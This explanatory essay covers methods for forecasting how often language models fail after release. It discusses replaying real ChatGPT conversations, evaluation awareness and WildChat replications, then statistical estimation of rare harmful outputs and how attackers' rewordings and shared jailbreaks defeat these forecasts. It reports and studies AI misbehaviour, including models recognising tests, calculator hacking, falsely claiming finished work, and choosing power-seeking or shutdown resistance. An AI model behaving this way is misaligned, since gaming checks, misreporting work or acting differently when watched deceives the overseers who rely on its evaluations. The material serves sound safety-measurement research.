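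The scoring rule explains why a few categories decided the overall result. If a grader flags *K* of *N* replies and the forecast was *p*, the score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and a lower score is better. The score measures how surprising the forecast makes the real count, and it gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones. The forecast for false statements was wrong by a factor of only 2.5, but it cost replay more than the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. Most kinds of prohibited content are so rare that they hardly affect the average. The test is therefore a poor guide to whether replay helps with the categories closest to misuse.

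The researchers disclose two mistakes that favoured replay. They copied GPT-5.2's rate of false statements as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simple assumption look much worse than it was. They also made an error in estimating rates from the challenging prompts. After both corrections, replay beat the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047), down from eight. They say this result should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that replay predicted directions successfully but doesn't mention that it failed to beat the previous model's rates.

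### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because people's conversations have changed since the sample was taken. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 reply to openings from its own conversations after release. This replay used the same model and openings as real use, so any difference between the two, apart from chance, had to come from the replay environment. The researchers then compared these replies with the model's replies to the older openings. Both replays used the same environment, so that difference came from the change in conversations.

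Suppose the real rate of some failure is 40 per 100,000, and the replay gives 10 with the new openings and 15 with the old ones. The replay environment made the estimate four times too low, and using the older conversations raised it by half. The two errors partly cancelled, so the final forecast of 15 was 2.7 times too low, a smaller error than the replay environment caused on its own.

In the real study, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect these errors arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging, because a developer has more control over its software than over its users.

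The effect of changing conversations may not stay small. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products released about three months apart, and the researchers warn that their results are not evidence about a model with very different abilities. Rates also changed a good deal while a single model was in use. In the typical category, they varied more during one model's use than between one model and the next, though OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. The researchers took conversation openings from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been better.

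Conversations in which a model uses tools are harder to replay than chat, because an unreleased model that edits files or sends requests on live systems could do real damage. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own employees. A judge compared a real ending with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, a database of past responses and read-only network services.

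### Whether models recognise the replay as a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real user. To measure this suspicion, called evaluation awareness, in GPT-5.2, the researchers asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether a transcript came from a test. They also used other copies to search the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about tests or oversight.

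| | Real traffic | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Replayed conversations looked almost exactly like real use on the first measure. The judge's reasoning suggested that it recognized traditional tests by obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a name like "solution". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

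The traditional tests in this comparison covered coding, mathematics, deception and cheating. They did not include attack campaigns or benchmarks of plain harmful requests, so we can't infer that models recognise 99% of misuse tests. Even when the judge could tell that a model was being tested, the model may not have noticed while working on the task. The two rows on reasoning are more relevant to whether it noticed, and the traditional tests vary widely in those rows.

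Models' awareness of being tested was slightly lower in replay than in real use. In an online discussion of the method by Williams and colleagues, one commenter suggested that models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens less often in a replay without simulated tools.

Newer models may be more likely to recognize a replayed conversation as a test. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original conversations. Several models had produced those original conversations, so part of the gap may come from how Astra tends to reason rather than from flaws in the replay. OpenAI also excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, and Astra still had about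 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This exclusion can miss tasks in which a model recognized the test but didn't mention it in its reasoning.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample its private traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues tested this method by having three GPT-5-series models reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The predicted failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would have the higher rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, somewhat better than the 50% expected by chance.

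Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a safeguard has halved the number of violations. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though the model in the original conversations had never behaved that way.

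The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours that mainly arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks, such as claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these behaviours were about 37 times those for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all kinds of misaligned behaviour, so they probably calculated the two averages differently, and a few very large errors may account for most of the higher figure. The poor results are unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

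Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning. In the study by Williams and colleagues, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance. Access to the reasoning should matter less for prohibited content, which a grader can judge from the reply alone.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that had also been through Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for provoking serious misbehaviour, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll point out that common faults, such as invented facts or poor judgement about when to refuse, may drive both rankings, so the match doesn't show that ordinary conversations reveal how models behave in extreme situations. The judge was an OpenAI model, which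 might have rated other OpenAI models too favourably. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but a judge from a different company would have been a better check.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a replication. An outside group could replay WildChat through any company's model, but would need that company's private traffic to check whether the forecasts were right.

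### Use in later system cards

OpenAI has used replay inconsistently in its safety documents since the study. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce prohibited content about as often as GPT-5.5. It identifies two statistically significant changes, a rise in prohibited sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and a fall in harmful responses about mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold (0.1) and did not correct for testing many categories. If it tested ten categories in which nothing had changed, it could expect about one false alarm.

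The card gives a median error of 1.2 times for prohibited content, compared with 1.5 in the study, but the lower figure covers only errors from the replay environment, because OpenAI obtained it by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. OpenAI also admits in the card that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed its software too much in the meantime. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to be the only public release for which OpenAI has published a check of its blind forecasts. OpenAI has also partly checked a forecast for internal use. Replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 when writing code for OpenAI's staff, and monitoring of its actual use found increases of similar size.

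In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the shift towards measuring actual traffic, arguing that being able to jailbreak a model into hateful statements matters little if hateful output is rare in practice. The argument is reasonable for hateful statements, but not for help with a weapon.

A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for an update to the models in ChatGPT, again used challenging prompts and simulated users, with no replay forecast. A forecast would have been useful because the simulated results didn't match those from real use. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of safe replies fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with the updated GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users, and it had not yet explained the discrepancy.

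OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. Serious misbehaviour fell from 73 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 with Astra on the same 54,218 tasks. The main sections of Astra's system card give scores for prohibited content on challenging prompts, but no forecast of how often it will occur in ordinary chats.

### What the forecasts say about misuse

Of the 20 categories, the two closest to misuse are help with violent crime and help with crime that involves no direct violence. The table gives the results for all three releases, per 100,000 replies.

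| Category and model | Previous model's real rate | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime, GPT-5.1 | 35.2 | 14.3 | 19.7 |
| Violent crime, GPT-5.2 | 19.7 | 6.2 | 24.9 |
| Violent crime, GPT-5.4 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Other crime, GPT-5.1 | 31.0 | 21.3 | 23.6 |
| Other crime, GPT-5.2 | 23.6 | 22.3 | 13.2 |
| Other crime, GPT-5.4 | 13.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |

Replay's forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in five of the six cases, which is better than its overall record for GPT-5.4. In the sixth, replay predicted that help with violent crime would become much rarer, but such help became more common, at four times the forecast rate. A developer that had relaxed its other safeguards because of that forecast would have made a serious mistake.

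These rates measure violating outputs, not misuse. None of the 20 categories deals specifically with biological weapons or hacking. Sheahan and Carroll tracked biological risk as a category but don't report its forecast separately.

Replay is probably most useful for comparing two models on the same real requests. In the earlier example of a product that became popular abroad, the developer could have replayed the same openings through both models. The mix of users would then have been identical, so it would have seen that the new model refused more harmful requests. The developer could also have measured how often each model helped with real harmful requests, which a benchmark author can only imitate.

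The forecasts miss the kinds of use that are missing from the traffic they are based on. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts and requests sent through OpenAI's API, where we might expect to find people who automate their attacks.

Regenerating only one reply can also undercount violations when the new model refuses less often. Suppose 100 people ask for prohibited help, and all of them give up when the old model refuses. The new model would help 50 of them, and each would then ask four more questions and get answers. A replay of the old conversations would find 50 violations, but real use would produce 250. In preliminary experiments, the researchers simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That result may hold for ordinary conversations but not for the few users who would keep asking once a model started to help them.

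Old conversations also can't contain attacks that nobody has invented yet. The study's check on GPT-5.4 covered only two weeks, starting a week after the release, so it would also have missed any jailbreak that spread later. A developer could partly make up for this by using the attacks its red-teamers have found to rewrite the harmful requests in old conversations, then replaying the conversations. That would show how often the attacks work on requests people really make, but the developer would still have to guess how many users would learn to use them.

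## Estimating failures too rare to sample

Replaying real conversations can measure how often a failure occurs only if it appears in the replay. The failures that worry developers most, such as substantial help with a weapon, may occur once in many millions of conversations. Statisticians can estimate such rates from far fewer tests, but only by making assumptions about what people will ask.

### How much a clean sample proves

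Suppose a developer grades *n* independent conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. With 100,000 clean conversations, the bound is 0.003%. On a product with a billion conversations a month, a rate just under that bound would mean almost 30,000 monthly failures.

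By the same formula, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. The developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and almost a billion to measure its rate to within 20%. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people now use language models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

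The bound also assumes that the grader misses nothing. If it catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. False alarms are a problem too, as in live traffic. At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 conversations, a sample of 30 million would produce about 30,000 false alarms and only about three real failures.

Conversations may not be independent either. If 100,000 conversations come from 10,000 people who each ask much the same thing ten times, the sample may be little more informative than 10,000 independent conversations, and the bound rises towards 0.03%. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that ignoring this dependence makes estimates look more precise than they are.

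### Testing the risky conversations more often

Testers who look for failures find more of them, but the number they find doesn't measure how often failures occur in use. Zhao illustrates this with an old study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. To estimate a failure rate from a search for failures, an analyst needs to know how often each kind of request occurs in use.

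Stratified sampling divides traffic into groups, called strata, and tests the risky ones more heavily. The analyst then weights each group's failure rate by its share of traffic, as when combining refusal rates for different groups of users. Williams and colleagues suggest that future deployment simulations use stratified sampling to estimate rare failures.

Suppose a filter finds that 1% of a product's conversations touch on a dangerous subject. The model fails in 1 in 1,000 of these and almost never in the rest, so the overall rate is about 10 per million. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 1,000 risky ones and about one failure, with a 37% chance of containing none. If the developer instead tests 50,000 risky conversations and 50,000 others, it should see about 50 failures, all in the risky group. The estimated overall rate is then 1% × 50/50,000, or 10 per million,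 with a margin of error of about 3 per million.

That margin covers only the risky group. The other 50,000 conversations came from the remaining 99% of traffic, and finding no failures in them is still consistent with a failure rate there of up to 60 per million. An unstratified sample of 100,000 conversations with one failure would have ruled out an overall rate above about 47 per million. Stratifying gives a much better estimate for the conversations the developer already suspected, but a weaker guarantee about the rest.

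The estimate also depends on accurate shares for each group. If a news story doubles the risky group's share to 2%, the true rate rises to about 20 per million, but a developer using last month's share would still report 10.

A missed stratum is harder to notice. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 disguises a dangerous request so well that the filter puts it in the safe group, and the model helps with half of them. These conversations add 5 failures per million, which raises the true rate by 50%. But the 50,000 tests of the supposedly safe group have a 78% chance of missing all of these failures.

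Software can also learn which inputs are likely to cause failures, so that a person doesn't have to define the groups. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies this approach to benchmark questions that models almost always answer correctly. Its method concentrates testing on the questions the model is most likely to get wrong, then corrects the estimate for this uneven sampling. For error rates of 0.01% to 0.1%, the paper reports a standard error of about 1% of the estimate. Plain random sampling would need about 100 million questions to be that precise at an error rate of 0.01%.

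Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. The analyst first finds a level of severity that only 10% of prompts exceed, then generates variations on those prompts that stay above it, finds a higher level that 10% of the variations exceed, and so on. Six stages reach an event with a probability of 0.1^6, or one in a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate, with as few as 200 tests, how often models write far too much or repeat themselves.

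This works well for length because an answer can become too long in small steps. There may be fewer steps between refusing to help with a weapon and giving a useful answer. Eshra and colleagues also generated their prompts by converting random numbers into text, and they describe the resulting probabilities as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

A search that finds nothing can also produce a falsely reassuring estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes this problem in tests on small models that estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched through possible inputs often found none that triggered the event. The best of the other methods depended on how heavily the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates. A method that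 tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised heavily, as a developer worried about a catastrophe might want.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. So far we have treated each conversation as either a failure or a success, which leaves out this variation. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model produces the harmful behaviour when it answers the query once.

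Two models can have the same failure rate but very different elicitation probabilities. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on every harmful query, while another always fails on one query in 10,000 and never on the rest. Both fail at the same rate if each user asks once, but someone who asks the first model any question 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer. Repeating a question to the second model doesn't change the result. Limiting repeated attempts would therefore help protect the first model but not the second, which needs a fix for the queries that always work.

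*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses elicitation probabilities to predict failures that haven't happened yet. Even if none of 1,000 test queries produces a harmful answer, some probably come closer than others. The method estimates how close the worst query would come if there were many more.

1. **Measure.** Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query, either by having the model answer it many times or by calculating the model's probability of writing a particular harmful answer.
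2. **Transform.** Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. **Fit the tail.** Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*.
4. **Extrapolate.** For *n* queries, find the score that only one query in *n* should exceed, *ψₙ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert it back to a probability, exp(−exp(−*ψₙ*)).

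The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three known patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, by analogy with training, where a model's errors shrink predictably as the amount of training grows. They leave testing which pattern fits best to later work.

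For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ (one in a million), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000). With ten times as many queries, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it shrinks by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

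Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each, a language model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table shows their average errors as multiples, converted from a logarithmic scale.

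| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 times | About 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 times | 333 times |

Most of these probabilities were tiny, so despite the error of 47 times, the predicted and actual risks were often both negligible. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method, so its errors tended to overstate the risk.

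The third forecast uses the formula 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*), which can give a high risk even when each query is very unlikely to get a harmful answer. If 500,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%.

In most of these tests, the researchers measured how likely the model was to write one exact sentence. This is quick to calculate but leaves out other wordings that would give the same help. They also ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered each query at least 100 times, and software checked the answers for a telling keyword. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. But a keyword can appear in a useless answer, and this test covered only 10,000 queries for each substance.

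The method also worked when nobody was trying to cause harm. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, telling it, for example, to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or resisting shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The questions were artificial, and a model's choice between two listed options may not match what it does in practice.

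The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test set. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating a million-fold. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they couldn't check this, and its tendency to overestimate grew with the length of the forecast. The line also depends on only ten queries, so a few unusual ones can change it substantially.

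### Sampling from a less safe model

Measuring a small elicitation probability by repetition takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how often small test samples miss rare harmful answers. The researchers gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B helped with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

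Some of that increase could come from the grader. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to get a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 attempts, even if the model never gave one. The grader can't have been wrong that often on Olmo's answers, or Olmo's figure would have been much higher, but it may have made more mistakes on other models' answers.

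To avoid so much repetition, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make a less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference. If the less safe version writes *k* answers *x*₁, …, *xₖ* to a query *c*, the estimated elicitation probability is

(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *P*(*xᵢ* | *c*) / *Q*(*xᵢ* | *c*).

Here *h* is 1 if the grader judges the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, *P* is the original model's probability of writing that answer, and *Q* is the less safe version's probability. A harmful answer that the less safe version is 5,000 times as likely to write as the original counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

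Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the less safe version does so in half of its attempts. In 500 attempts, the original has a 95% chance of giving no harmful answers, while the less safe version gives about 250. Each of those answers gets a weight of 1/5,000, because the original is 5,000 times less likely to give a harmful answer. The estimate is then 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's actual rate. In practice the weights vary from answer to answer, and the estimate becomes unreliable if a few large weights dominate it.

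The less safe version therefore has to stay close to the original. Angell and colleagues create it by partly suppressing the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. They can also blend its word choices with the original's, or let it write the first few words and have the original finish. They choose the settings that should give the smallest error. On the harmful requests, their estimates from 1,000 answers generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

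That comparison can't validate the smallest estimates. For one request, the method estimates the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 at about 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check with 10,000 ordinary answers. The estimate will also usually be too low if the original model sometimes fails in a way that the less safe version almost never does. If half of the original's harmful answers were of that kind, a modest sample from the less safe version would probably miss them and give about half the true probability.

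The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models. The published tests also cover only single questions to models that don't reason before answering. Current flagship models reason first and often work through long tasks, so it isn't clear that the same savings would apply to them.

Angell and colleagues also measured how much the wording of a request matters. They used another model to rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each; the rewrites were not designed to defeat the safeguards. They often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rewrite that raised it most. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will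 respond when someone words the same request differently.

The researchers tested whether estimates for some rewrites of the same requests could predict the highest risk among the others. If a share *F* of queries has an elicitation probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is 1 − *F*^*n*. Predictions from 30% of the rewrites matched the other 70% well. But the researchers split the rewrites at random, so nearly every query in the 70% was probably a rewording of a request they had already tested. Predicting the risk from new requests would be harder.

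### When attackers change the queries

All these methods assume that future queries will come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues say that they study only changes in the number of queries, and that real attackers may adapt to the model's answers. In their misuse tests, they used the same instructions to generate the queries for making forecasts and the queries for checking those forecasts.

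A skilled attacker breaks this assumption by keeping what works and discarding the rest. Even simple selection among rewrites can matter a lot. In a test of 100 requests with 100 attempts at each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording, but to 61% when the researchers used the rewrite they had estimated to be the most dangerous. An attacker couldn't use their method on a closed model, but could find a wording that works by trial and error.

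In the earlier example, the worst of 100,000 queries was forecast to work 1.7% of the time. That forecast would remain correct for 100,000 queries of the tested kind even if an expert wrote a query that worked 90% of the time. If thousands of people then used the expert's query, the number of failures would depend mostly on how many people copied it, and no curve fitted to the old queries could predict that.

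Repeating the forecast after release would help with gradual changes. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, which could warn a developer that users are getting close to a harmful answer before anyone gets one. A shared jailbreak may leave no time for a warning, because it could succeed the first time it appears in the traffic.

Searching deliberately for the worst query avoids having to assume a distribution of queries. But Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare ever to matter in use, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. Zhao distinguishes reliability, the chance of failure under stated conditions of use, from security, which concerns people who try to make a system fail. In Zhao's view, evidence of reliability does not replace a separate argument about security.

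### Expert attacks as a separate stratum

A developer could try to combine the two kinds of evidence by treating expert attacks as a stratum of their own. If *w* is the share of conversations that are expert attacks, then

overall rate = (1 − *w*) × ordinary rate + *w* × expert success rate.

A developer can estimate the expert success rate from red-team attacks and the ordinary rate from a sample of traffic. Neither source gives a reliable value for *w*, because the developer decides how many attacks the red team makes, and a traffic sample is unlikely to contain enough expert attacks for a useful count.

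The table shows how much this matters, using figures from earlier invented examples. Experts succeed in 2% of attempts, and ordinary use produces 10 failures per million conversations, including 0.01 extreme ones. We also assume that experts seek only extreme help and make one attempt per conversation.

| Share of conversations that are expert attacks | Extra failures per million | Increase in all failures | Increase in extreme failures |
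|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.002 | 0.02% | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 2% | 20-fold |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 200% | 2,000-fold |

When estimating total failures, the developer can ignore expert attacks unless they are fairly common. But experts would cause half of all extreme failures even if they made up only one conversation in 2 million. An estimate of extreme failures can therefore be almost meaningless if the weight given to expert attacks is uncertain, though the same uncertainty has little effect on an estimate of total failures.

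A developer could get a rough lower limit for *w* by searching all its traffic for signs of expert attacks, such as known jailbreaks or many slight variations on one request. The search would miss the attackers who hide best, who may also be the most successful. Surveys of online forums could suggest how many people have the necessary skill, and the time and money a successful attack takes could suggest how many of them would try. These sources might narrow the range for *w* to a factor of ten or a hundred.

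The value would also change over time, because a published jailbreak can raise both the number of attacks and their success rate. If attacks rose from 1 in 100,000 conversations to 1 in 10,000, and their success rate rose from 2% to 90%, failures would rise from 0.2 to 90 per million conversations.

It therefore makes sense to separate copied attacks from new ones. When a jailbreak is public, a developer can measure its success rate by testing it on many requests and estimate its share of traffic by searching for similar text. Both figures may change within days, but the developer can keep measuring them. Nobody can measure the future share of attacks that haven't been invented yet, but a developer can calculate the failure rate for a range of shares, as in the table, and state which share its release decision assumes.
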